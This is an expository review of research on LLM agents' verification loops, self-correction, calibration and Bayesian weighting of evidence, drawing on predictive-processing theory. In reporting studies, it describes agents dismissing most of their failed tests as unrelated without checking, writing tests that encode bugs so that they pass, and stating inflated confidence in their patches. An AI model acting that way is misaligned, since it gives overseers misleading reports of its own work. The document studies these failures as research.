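| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | BBEH, first answer | BBEH, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

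Revision turned a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of SAT problems, but in as many as 13.25% of BBEH questions. Within BBEH, revision tended to help more on types of tasks that were easier to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after revision in the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue and nothing marks it as right or wrong. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, not with other uses of the extra computing, so a fresh attempt might account for some of the gain. But the low rate of spoiled answers on SAT suggests that the models really were checking.

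Models often miss errors they are able to find. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models saw the same wrong claim, word for word, either in their own reasoning or labelled as coming from an outside source. They pointed it out and rejected it more often when it had the outside label. In many cases they had worked out the right answer but didn't act on it. The label added no evidence about the claim, so a lack of evidence can't fully explain why they missed the error.

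A model's earlier output can also cause later errors. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a conversation in which a model wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators. When it was next asked for an abstract, it copied the list. When the experimenters removed the model's earlier replies from the conversation, it did not repeat the mistake.

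Training can help a model make better use of what it already has. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own verdicts about their own solutions to logic puzzles. This raised the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 3 4B model from 31.0% to 44.8%. Training with the true solutions raised it to 53.3%. The 12B version reached 52.8% on its own verdicts, almost the same as the 53.6% it reached with true ones. The small model's gains levelled off after a few rounds, and Qi and colleagues doubt that this kind of training can reliably teach a model to solve much harder problems.

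### Evidence from the environment

Agents that operate websites and desktop programs get outside evidence at every step, because the screen, the closest thing they have to sensory input, shows what the last action did. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) went through 1,259 recordings of such agents and marked 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In one recording, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to carry on.

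The study has no comparison group of agents that couldn't see the screen, so it doesn't measure how much the screen contributed. The other 678 errors also show that feedback is not enough by itself, since many mistakes have visible consequences that the agent still has to recognize.

### The Leni measurements

Dastidar and the Leni team report the most detailed figures on a loop with an outside check, from tests of a system they developed and sell. They ran it on 400 spreadsheet tasks from a public benchmark that requires every cell in the answer region to be right. The system scored 91.25%. Its main model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.25% by itself, but the team took that figure from the benchmark's leaderboard, where the model had only a three-line prompt, and did not rerun the test.

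Of the 11 points between the two scores, 9.5 came from better prompts and the software around the model, including a step in which the model validated its own work. The verification loop, with its LibreOffice recalculation and small trained verifier, added the remaining 1.5 points, or six tasks. It ran on 397 of the tasks, with these results:

| | Workbook right | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier approved it | 357 | 32 |
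| Verifier flagged it | 0 | 8 |

The verifier caught 8 of the 40 errors, and the main model then repaired 6 of those. The verifier raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks, which puts its true false-alarm rate below about 1%. The defects in the repaired workbooks became visible only on recalculation. Most often, LibreOffice had evaluated a formula differently than the main model had assumed.

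The team has not yet sorted the 32 missed errors by cause. One likely cause is that the outside evidence, a recalculation, shows what a formula yields but not what the user wanted. A formula that adds up the wrong column recalculates without an error. To catch the mistake, the small model has to interpret the task correctly, and it may misinterpret it the same way the main model did.

The team also gave the comparison back to the model that had written the workbook. LibreOffice still did the recalculation, but rescues fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the drop to a model's tendency to rationalize cells it has just written when asked to verify them. That is plausible, and it agrees with the finding that models reject a claim more readily when it seems to come from someone else. But the evidence is weak, because each result comes from a single internal run and the difference of four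 tasks in 400 is only one percentage point. Dastidar advises readers to treat differences under about three points as unresolved. The small verifier also differs from the main model in two ways: it did not write the workbook, and the team had trained it for exactly this job. The team did not test a large model from another company, which would help to separate these two factors.

The team also did not run baselines with equal compute, such as letting the main model make several attempts and choosing the best. The loop rescued six tasks, but we don't know how many extra attempts would have rescued with the same compute.

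Another part of the system has no outside check. It handles questions that rest on something made up, such as a fictitious accounting method. A small trained model splits the question into separate claims and accepts or rejects each one before the main model answers. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model, the share of such questions that the system rejected rose from 87% to 97%. Dastidar observes that without this step, the main model often partly detected the fabrication but flagged it only in a caveat. The main model therefore often had the relevant information already, and the procedure made it usable.

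### How accurate a verifier has to be

Dastidar combines these quantities in a formula for the reliability of one step with a verifier attached:

p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

- p is the probability that the step is right before the check, and p' the probability that it is right afterwards.
- c is the catch rate, the probability that the verifier flags a wrong step.
- r is the fix rate, the probability that the agent repairs an error once the verifier has flagged it.
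- f is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the verifier flags a step that was right.
- b is the breakage rate, the probability that a needless repair damages a correct step.

The first term is the share of steps that were right and stayed right, and the second is the share that were wrong and became right. For an agent whose steps are right 90% of the time, with the catch and fix rates from the spreadsheet tasks (0.20 and 0.75) and no false alarms, p' = 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.915. If a task needs ten steps that succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing it rises from about 35% (0.90¹⁰) to about 41% (0.915¹⁰).

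If the verifier instead flags one correct step in ten, and half of those needless repairs make the step wrong, the first term drops to 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 and p' is 0.87. Ten steps in a row then succeed only 25% of the time, and the agent would do better with no verifier.

A loop helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. For the agent above, if half of needless repairs do damage, the verifier must raise false alarms on fewer than about 3.3% of correct steps. If the agent's steps are right 99% of the time, the limit falls to 0.3%. Better agents therefore need verifiers with lower false-alarm rates, because they make fewer errors for the verifier to catch and take more correct steps that a needless repair could damage.

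Zhang derives the same relation for self-correction, replacing fb with the rate at which a model changes right answers to wrong ones and cr with the rate at which it corrects wrong answers. On school maths, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers. Because only 17.4% of its answers were right at first, its accuracy rose to 43.0%. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would fall to about 76%. This may partly explain why self-correction seems to help in some studies and hurt in others.

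Repeating the loop makes the starting accuracy matter less. If the rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards cr / (cr + fb). With the error-prone verifier above, that is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75, so an agent that starts at 90% falls towards 75% and one that starts at 50% rises towards it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a limit of this kind for intrinsic self-correction and finds it fairly low in practice. Outside feedback raises the limit because the agent then changes fewer right answers to wrong ones.

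The rates probably don't stay constant, though. A verifier removes the errors it detects, so the remaining errors are ones it has already missed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. If so, c and r fall as p rises, and figures from one system can't be applied to a better one.

### Checks built from the mistake

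In the formula, the verifier is equally likely to catch every error. That is least realistic when the check and the work rest on the same mistaken idea. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (Beránek, 2026) discusses agents that decide whether two database records refer to the same company. Such an agent might wrongly take two firms with similar names to be one, search for both names together, find a page that mentions both, and count the page as confirmation. The page is relevant to the query, but the search would have returned it even if the firms were unrelated.

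Beránek calls this apparent verification. The gap between what the agent expects and what it observes shrinks even though the hypothesis is false, because the hypothesis shaped the observation. He presents this as a possible mechanism and reports no experiment. He proposes letting the agent reason with whatever it finds but requiring separate evidence for the specific claim before it changes the database permanently. Several pages from one query would not count as independent support.

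In experiments on computer code, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for real programs with known bugs. In one program, a function that compares two pieces of text wrongly reported a difference whenever the program stored them in different formats. A model that saw this code wrote a test that requires the function to report a difference, so the test passes while the bug remains and fails once somebody fixes it.

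Misguided tests made up 3.84% of the tests that the models wrote from buggy code and 0.46% of those they wrote from corrected code. Tests that would expose the bug made up 2.98% of those written from buggy code and 8.51% of those written from corrected code. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from corrected code also tended to write the most misguided tests from buggy code.

The models wrote better tests when they first described what the function was for and then worked from that description alone. Misguided tests fell to 2.69% and useful ones rose to 4.50%. Most of the benefit disappeared if the models could still see the buggy code alongside the description. They did better without the code because they took it as evidence of what its author intended, whereas an ideal reasoner never gains by discarding information.

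Current agents have the same weakness. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend software features in stages without outside feedback, and scored each stage with hidden tests. Stages passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the agent's own last tests had passed, and 45.2% of the time when they had failed. For Claude Opus 5.5 the two figures were 68.6% and 68.1%, so its own test results barely predicted whether a stage would pass the hidden tests.

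The agent's own tests were least reliable when it was building on an earlier mistake. If the previous stage had failed and the agent's tests now passed, the new stage passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, which suggests that detecting errors is harder than repairing them. Agents also dismissed 321 of 367 failed final tests as unrelated to their work or as failures that predated it, but they had checked by running the test on the earlier code in only 23 of those cases.

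These agents had an outside check in one sense, because a real computer ran their tests. But the computer supplies only the output of each test. The agent supplies the input and the expected output, so if it has misread the specification, the program can pass the test and both can be wrong. Wang and colleagues looked at 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the specification had stated the violated requirement outright.

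*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes how tests and code can develop together so that they are consistent with each other but incomplete. Most of the failed programs in that study had passed the agent's own tests. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), every agent-written test passed, yet the finished program could build little more than a simple C program. Fixing what the tests had missed took about another week. The developers came to rely on evidence independent of the agent, such as the original project's existing tests and realistic workloads.

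A check built from a mistaken idea can also reject good work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers, programs that judge whether an agent has completed a task. The verifiers rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. In a banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless query about past disputes off its list of permitted operations. The model tested its verifier only on solutions that lacked the query, and submitted it without seeing it accept any valid solution. The verifier then rejected all nine valid solutions that Yin and colleagues had prepared.

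Kimi K3 had the highest acceptance rate, 70.2%, which means a false-alarm rate of about 0.30, far above what Leni measured for its trained verifier. Kimi K3's verifiers also caught 83.2% of wrong solutions. With those rates, and p at 0.90 and r at 0.75 as before, a loop would help only if fewer than about 23% of needless repairs did damage.

People can fall into the same trap. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many assumed the numbers had to go up in twos, proposed triples such as 8, 10, 12, heard that these fitted, and announced the wrong rule. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. The feedback they received was true and came from outside, but they had tested only triples that fitted both their guess and the actual rule. An agent makes much the same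 mistake when it tests its code only on the cases it had in mind.

According to predictive processing, expectations routinely influence where the eyes turn and how much weight an error gets. A walker who takes a dark shape for a bag may not look for a tail. She may even discount a glimpse of one, just as the brain discounts signals that the arm is still at rest just before the arm moves to scratch the chin. But her expectation does not determine what light reaches her eyes when she looks.

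The senses also deliver a lot of information nobody looked for. If the shape miaows, the walker hears it even if she hadn't considered that it might be a cat. A verification loop usually observes only what someone has told it to observe, so an agent that doesn't test an empty discount code won't see that it crashes the shop.

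## Updating a belief in proportion to the evidence

Evidence from outside a model can still be weak. A test may fail because the code is wrong, because the test is wrong or because a server was slow. In an ordinary verification loop, the model responds to all three in much the same way, by reading the failure message and rewriting its answer.

A Bayesian reasoner would first shift probability between several hypotheses, by an amount that depends on how reliable the evidence is. She might then rewrite the code, rerun the test, or leave the code alone. Rewriting replaces one answer with another, but a revised belief can shift back if the next piece of evidence supports the opposite conclusion.

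### A patch and a failed test

Suppose a coding agent writes a patch to fix a bug and assigns a probability of 0.7 that the patch is correct. It then runs a test that fails on 5% of correct patches and 80% of incorrect ones, and the test fails. The probability that the patch is correct and the test fails is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the probability that the patch is incorrect and the test fails is 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24. The total probability that the test fails is therefore 0.275, so the posterior probability that the patch is correct is 0.035 / 0.275, or about 0.127.

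The effect of the test is easier to see in odds. Before the test, the odds were 7 to 3 that the patch was right. A failure is 16 times as likely on a wrong patch as on a right one, so it divides any prior odds by 16. An agent that started with a probability of 0.99 would still be at 0.86 after the same failure.

The surprisal of the failure is −ln 0.275, or 1.29 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Variational free energy adds to this the distance between the agent's belief and the exact posterior. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) splits surprisal into complexity minus accuracy, and free energy splits in the same way for any belief:

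F = KL(q(s) || p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second term, including its minus sign, measures inaccuracy. It is large when the belief favours states in which the observation was improbable. The table compares three responses to the failed test.

| Belief that the patch is right | Complexity | Inaccuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
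| 0.70 (unchanged) | 0 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 0.127 (the posterior) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| 0 (certainly wrong) | 1.20 | 0.22 | 1.43 |

The entries are rounded. An agent that ignores the failure has zero complexity but explains the failure badly. An agent that treats the failure as proof that the patch is wrong explains it best, but changes its belief more than one test justifies. Doing so adds only 0.14 nats of free energy here, because the test is good.

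Suppose instead that the test is unreliable and fails on 40% of right patches and 60% of wrong ones. A failure multiplies the odds that the patch is right by only two thirds, which gives a posterior of 0.61. The agent would need seven independent failures of this test to shift its belief as far as one failure of the good test would. Leaving the belief at 0.7 gives a free energy of 0.79, against 0.78 at the exact posterior, so ignoring the failure is nearly optimal. Lowering the belief to zero gives 1.71. A loop that rewrites the code after every failure treats both tests the same way, although a failure of the second test gives it little reason to change anything.

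Programmers often rerun a test whose result they doubt. If the unreliable test fails and then passes, the two results cancel and the probability returns to 0.70, but the same sequence from the good test leaves it at only 0.41. Both figures assume that repeated runs on the same patch are independent. A loop that reruns a test until it passes would commit the patch in either case.

How likely a positive result is to be correct depends on the prior as well as the test's accuracy. De Vries gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have. A test detects 95% of cases but also comes back positive for 15% of healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 6% chance of having the disease. A verifier with the same error rates would raise mostly false alarms about an agent whose work is right 99% of the time.

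### Precision

When the hidden state is a quantity such as a temperature, precision does the work that the test's error rates did above. A woman expects her cellar to be at 10 degrees, with a variance of 4. Her thermometer reads 16. If both the prior and the thermometer's errors are Gaussian, her new estimate is

10 + K × (16 − 10), where K = prior variance / (prior variance + observation variance)

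A good thermometer, with variance 1, gives a K of 4/5 and an estimate of 14.8 degrees. A poor one, with variance 16, gives a K of 4/20 and an estimate of 11.2 degrees. The prediction error is six degrees both times, so its size alone doesn't determine how far the belief should move. K is the observation's share of the total precision, to which the prior contributes 1/4 and the thermometer 1 or 1/16.

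*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) uses this weighted average to model an observer with a fixed prior. For a series of observations, it uses the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method that repeats the calculation at every step. The filter also adds some variance before each new observation, because the world may have changed since the last one. Otherwise, the observer would grow more and more certain and eventually stop responding to new observations.

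People weight their senses in roughly this way. In 2002 the psychologists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge they could both see and feel. As the experimenters made the image noisier, people relied more on touch, by close to the amount the formula gives.

In predictive processing, every prediction error has a weight of this kind, and the brain must estimate the weights as well as the hidden states. Harriet Feldman and Karl Friston proposed in 2010 that attention is the effect of these estimates. On their account, attending to a place means expecting precise signals from it, which gives errors there more influence. They suggested that the brain does this by turning up the gain of the neurons that carry the errors. In their simulation of a classic experiment, a cue showed a simulated observer where a target would probably appear. The cue raised the expected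 precision at that place, and the observer recognized a target there faster, as people do.

A brain that minimizes free energy cannot eliminate its errors by giving them no weight. For a single Gaussian error ε with precision π, the relevant part of F is ½(πε² − ln π). Lowering π shrinks the first term, but −ln π grows without limit. Over many observations, the best precision is one divided by the average squared error, so a thermometer that is typically off by four degrees should be assigned a variance of 16. A system needs some record of past errors to calculate this, so an agent would need to track how often each of its tools had been wrong.

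### What a loop holds in place of a belief

Formal descriptions of agents often include a belief. In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that updates a belief state b_t after each step from its memory, its last action, the reward and the new observation. They call the belief state the most fundamental unit of the agent's loop and define it as the agent's subjective understanding of its environment. The update can be any function of those inputs. The notation therefore doesn't show that a working agent holds a probability distribution or revises it by Bayes' rule.

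The most obvious place for an agent to store its belief is the context window, the text that the model reads before each step. It contains the patch, the test output and much of the model's earlier reasoning. An ideal reasoner could compute the posterior from a complete history. But the history records that the test failed without giving the patch's updated probability of being right, 0.127, and it seldom includes the test's error rates. Many long-running agents also summarize old context to save space, and a summary such as "the first patch was wrong" omits how strong the evidence was.

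A confidence score is closer to a belief than a written plan is, because a plan usually commits to one account of the problem. For a question with two answers, such as whether the patch is right, a single probability gives the complete distribution. Whether the score works as a belief depends on how it changes with new evidence and whether it affects the agent's next action. Dastidar's four stages don't require a score, since a verifier that only flags or approves is enough to run them. Some agents have an explicit distribution, including the cooking agent that estimates which job its teammate is doing.

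At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. These are probabilities of observations, while q(s) is a distribution over their causes, and the same forecast can go with different beliefs about the cause. Suppose the bug in the shop's code is either in the price calculation or in the database, and the next test will fail with a probability of 0.8 in both cases. The forecast is then 0.8 whether the agent is sure that the database is at fault or has no idea. The right repair depends on the cause, and the forecast for this test contains no information about it.

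Predictive processing doesn't require the brain to represent probabilities explicitly. According to *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing*, brain states need only parametrize distributions over hidden states and change in a way that an observer can consistently interpret as Bayesian updating. By that standard, a language model with no explicit belief in its loop might still have one in its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can look for it there, or first test whether agents behave as if they had such a belief.

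### How agents weight unreliable evidence

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that common agent frameworks and benchmarks treat a tool's response as an accurate account of what happened. In the patch example, this would mean treating the test as if it were never wrong.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured what agents do when that assumption is false. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a second model that summarized documents, and a program that ran calculations, then altered the tools' responses to include plausible errors. The first column shows how often the agents put the false content in their final answers, and the second shows how often they did so on items they could answer correctly without the tool.

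| Tool | All items | Items the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models correctly named the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also adopted about half of the false search results.

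An ideal reasoner would sometimes adopt a false but plausible search result, because search results are usually more reliable than a model's memory, particularly about recent events. It is harder to defend the 12.6% of cases in which agents adopted an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

In the clearest test of weighting, Yang and colleagues attached a reliability score to the false search results and told six models to take it into account. The models adopted 71.5% of the results labelled 0.10, 71.8% of those labelled 0.50 and 73.7% of those labelled 0.95. The words "Low" and "High" made slightly more difference, at 70.3% and 74.9%. Without any label, the models adopted 75.4%. Naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X reduced this slightly, to between 71.1% and 72.4%. A Bayesian who believed the labels would hardly treat 0.10 and 0.95 almost alike,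 although a model might distrust the labels. A model with no idea of the answer might also reasonably repeat even a source that is right one time in ten.

The source of the information mattered much more for calculations. The same six models adopted 40.2% of false outputs that came from the tool, but only 1.8% of the same outputs when the user supplied them. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the source alone may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that the models could reject these numbers.

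An ideal agent that knows how reliable its tools are never expects to do worse by consulting them, leaving aside the resources used, because it can give a worthless response zero weight. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports large losses from bad search results. The study kept the agent and its loop the same and changed only what the searches returned. On questions that require several facts, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 when every search returned text from the wrong pages. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. Neither model knew in advance that the search tool was faulty, but repeated irrelevant pages should have lowered their trust in it. When only the early results were misleading and later searches worked, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1. The agents could therefore use good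 evidence to correct bad evidence, and the damage came from giving full weight to a source that stayed bad.

Models do much better when the problem states the reliabilities. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios about working with an imperfect partner. The instructions stated how the partner's performance varied and what each choice cost, so Chu and Huang could compute the best decision at each of three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

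Many of the remaining errors were errors of degree. In one scenario, the cheapest choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they chose too much both times. In some scenarios, Chu and Huang supplied the exact posterior, which removed some errors and introduced others, so part of the difficulty lies in acting on a belief rather than forming one.

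Estimation tasks allow a more direct comparison with the precision formula. In one experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six models estimated a marker's position on a line from a noisy image and a sentence giving a range that conflicted slightly with the image. All six gave the image more weight when its weight under the formula was higher, but they adjusted too little. For each one-unit increase under the formula, the models' weights rose by between 0.11 and 0.82 units, assuming the stated range represents a uniform distribution.

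But between 39% and 78% of the answers were exact copies of the midpoint of the stated range. Average behaviour can look like precision weighting even if no single answer combines the sentence and the image. For example, a model that copies the sentence on 70% of trials and reads the image on the rest would appear, on average, to give the image a weight of 0.3.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee good weighting. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini judged distances in a maze almost perfectly from a text description and much worse from an image. When given both, it put too much weight on the image. Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, combined text and images better than the precision-weighted average, which is possible because that average is optimal only among linear combinations.

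Models also differ in the direction of their errors. All the models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) adjusted their probabilities too little, though larger ones came closer to Bayes' rule. Reasoning models choosing experiments in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) overreacted to new data, mostly when the first results came in.

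Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, would be the closest real case to the unreliable test above. Few studies directly measure how agents respond to them, but agents probably meet many. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic analysis that didn't run the tests flagged 43.5% of agent-written tests as possibly flaky, compared with 30.1% of human-written ones. Agents more often wrote tests that depended on random values or on files. The agents in *FeatureArc* made the opposite mistake. They dismissed most of their failed final tests, usually without checking whether that was justified, and so in effect gave the failures almost no weight.

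A designer can instead build the weighting into the system. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes an agent that consults other models and keeps an explicit estimate of each one's reliability, updating it whenever the agent learns whether the advice was right. As the experimenters fed six advisors more misleading information, the advisors' accuracy fell and so did the agent's estimates. The estimates didn't match the advisors' actual accuracy, partly because the formula always leaves some chance that an advisor is right. Still, this memory serves the same function as precision in the theory, because a source's past errors determine its future weight.

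### Stated confidence and actual success

The patch example started from a probability of 0.7, but the probabilities agents state for their patches are often far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models write patches for 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the chance that it was right. The reviewer could read the code but not run it.

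| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If an agent's prior is wrong, its updated belief will be wrong too, even when it updates correctly. Suppose the good test from the patch example passes. An agent that starts at 0.73 moves to 0.93. If the right prior is 0.35, the agent should move only to 0.72, which may be too low to commit the patch without another check.

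Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell at least as much in the runs that went on to succeed. The averages for successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout, so hardly any of the change reflected evidence about the particular patch.

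Asking the reviewer to look for bugs brought its stated confidence closer to the success rate. But GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on right and wrong patches, so lowering all its estimates equally would have worked as well. For the other two models, confidence fell more on wrong patches, as it should, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it states 0.7. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated. An agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks and always states 0.35 has no calibration error, but its estimates are useless for deciding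 which patches to check.

The kind of tool also affects confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools, on questions that it got wrong every time. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 to 0.95 after training with a search tool. On one set of competition maths problems, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 after training with a code interpreter, though 0.87 is still very high for answers that were all wrong. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' feedback, which is noisy and ambiguous from a search but deterministic from running code.

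Training can improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for confidence that matches the outcome. It uses a proper scoring rule, under which an agent scores highest on average by reporting its true probability. In a text-based game of household tasks, a small model's expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not drop. Most of the improvement came from recognizing at the first step which tasks it would fail. Distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder. The agent had therefore acquired a better prior, but the evidence that it updated well during the task is weaker.

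### Beliefs in the activations

A model that states its confidence poorly may still have a belief. A trained network might update a probability distribution in its activations but fail to report it, much as a cyclist can balance without being able to explain how. Some direct evidence supports this possibility.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so those are unlikely to be in the language models' training data. Because the exact posterior over the hidden states is known at every step, researchers can look for it inside the network.

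They did so with linear probes, simple regressions that predict a quantity from the activations. The probes' best R², the share of variation they explained, ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes. When the experimenters shuffled the posteriors, the probes failed. For some families of processes, the activations also contained more information about the hidden states than the true probabilities of the next letter do. This separates a belief about causes from a forecast of the next observation, as in the case of the two possible bugs.

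Balcells and colleagues then changed the part of the activations that the probes had identified, so that it encoded a different posterior. The models' predictions shifted towards what the new posterior implied, but inserting a random belief did not produce the target prediction. This is good evidence that the networks use the information, but it doesn't show that they use all of it, since the effect could come from just the part that determines the next letter. The experiment also covered only models with a few billion parameters, on processes chosen because the models could predict them well.

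Studies of smaller networks agree with this. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), changing a network's internal representation altered its predictions in line with Bayes' rule. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), experimenters edited a network's belief about one part of a system separately from its beliefs about the rest. However, results depend on where the network is probed. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that the final layer of a small network matched the Bayesian posterior, but the intermediate stage had a markedly different structure.

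None of this involved an agent with a patch and a failed test. For such an agent, a probe for the probability that the patch is right should read about 0.7 before the test, about 0.13 after the good test fails and about 0.61 after the unreliable one fails, even though the error message is the same. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) adds stricter requirements for claims about internal states. The proposed states must predict how the system moves between them in new data, interventions on them must produce specific effects, and the results must be compared with those from an untrained network. Without such controls, the probe may be computing the probability itself instead of reading it from the agent's activations. An experiment would also have to show that the belief guides action. Editing the activations to encode a higher probability that the patch is right should make the agent more inclined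 to rerun the test and less inclined to rewrite the code.

Current models seem weakest at acting on their beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games against opponents with a hidden strategy, card or role. In four of five comparisons, probes of the models' activations identified the hidden fact more accurately than the models did when asked. In repeated two-player games, choosing the best response to the probe's reading would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, the models' choices shifted in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

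Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in their agents. Probes on three models could distinguish true from false calculator outputs almost perfectly, although the models often accepted the false ones too. Two reasoning models mentioned a conflict in at least 87.9% of the calculations where they then adopted the false number. Yang and colleagues added the internal signal to the activations as the models wrote, to try to strengthen it. This generally made the models adopt fewer false outputs, but at the strongest setting all three also became less accurate when the calculator was right.

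## Layers, message passing and learning

Probes can find a belief in a network's activations, but they don't show how the network arrived at it. Predictive coding is a proposed mechanism for this. Predictions pass down and errors pass up while all the layers adjust their activity together, until the errors stop shrinking. The connections between the layers change only after that. The messages in a verification loop have different contents, and they don't change any connections within a task.

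### Rao and Ballard's model

Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex takes small patches of photographs as its input. In a version with two layers, x is the patch as a list of pixel values, r₁ is the activity of the first layer and r₂ is the activity of the second. The weights W₁ turn r₁ into a prediction of the patch, and the weights W₂ turn r₂ into a prediction of r₁. This gives two prediction errors:

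e₀ = x − W₁r₁

e₁ = r₁ − W₂r₂

The network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors, E = ½(|e₀|² + |e₁|²). While the weights stay fixed, the activities move in small steps that reduce E, with λ setting the size of the steps:

Δr₁ = λ(W₁ᵀe₀ − e₁)

Δr₂ = λW₂ᵀe₁

The superscript T means that errors travel through the same weights as the predictions, in the opposite direction. In the first equation, W₁ᵀe₀ pushes r₁ towards a better prediction of the patch, and −e₁ pulls it towards what the second layer predicted. Once the activities have settled, the weights change at a slower rate, η:

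ΔW₁ = ηe₀r₁ᵀ

ΔW₂ = ηe₁r₂ᵀ

Each weight changes by the product of the error at one end of its connection and the activity at the other. This rule is local, meaning it needs no information from elsewhere in the network. Rao and Ballard's full model also scales each error by its precision and penalizes large activities and weights.

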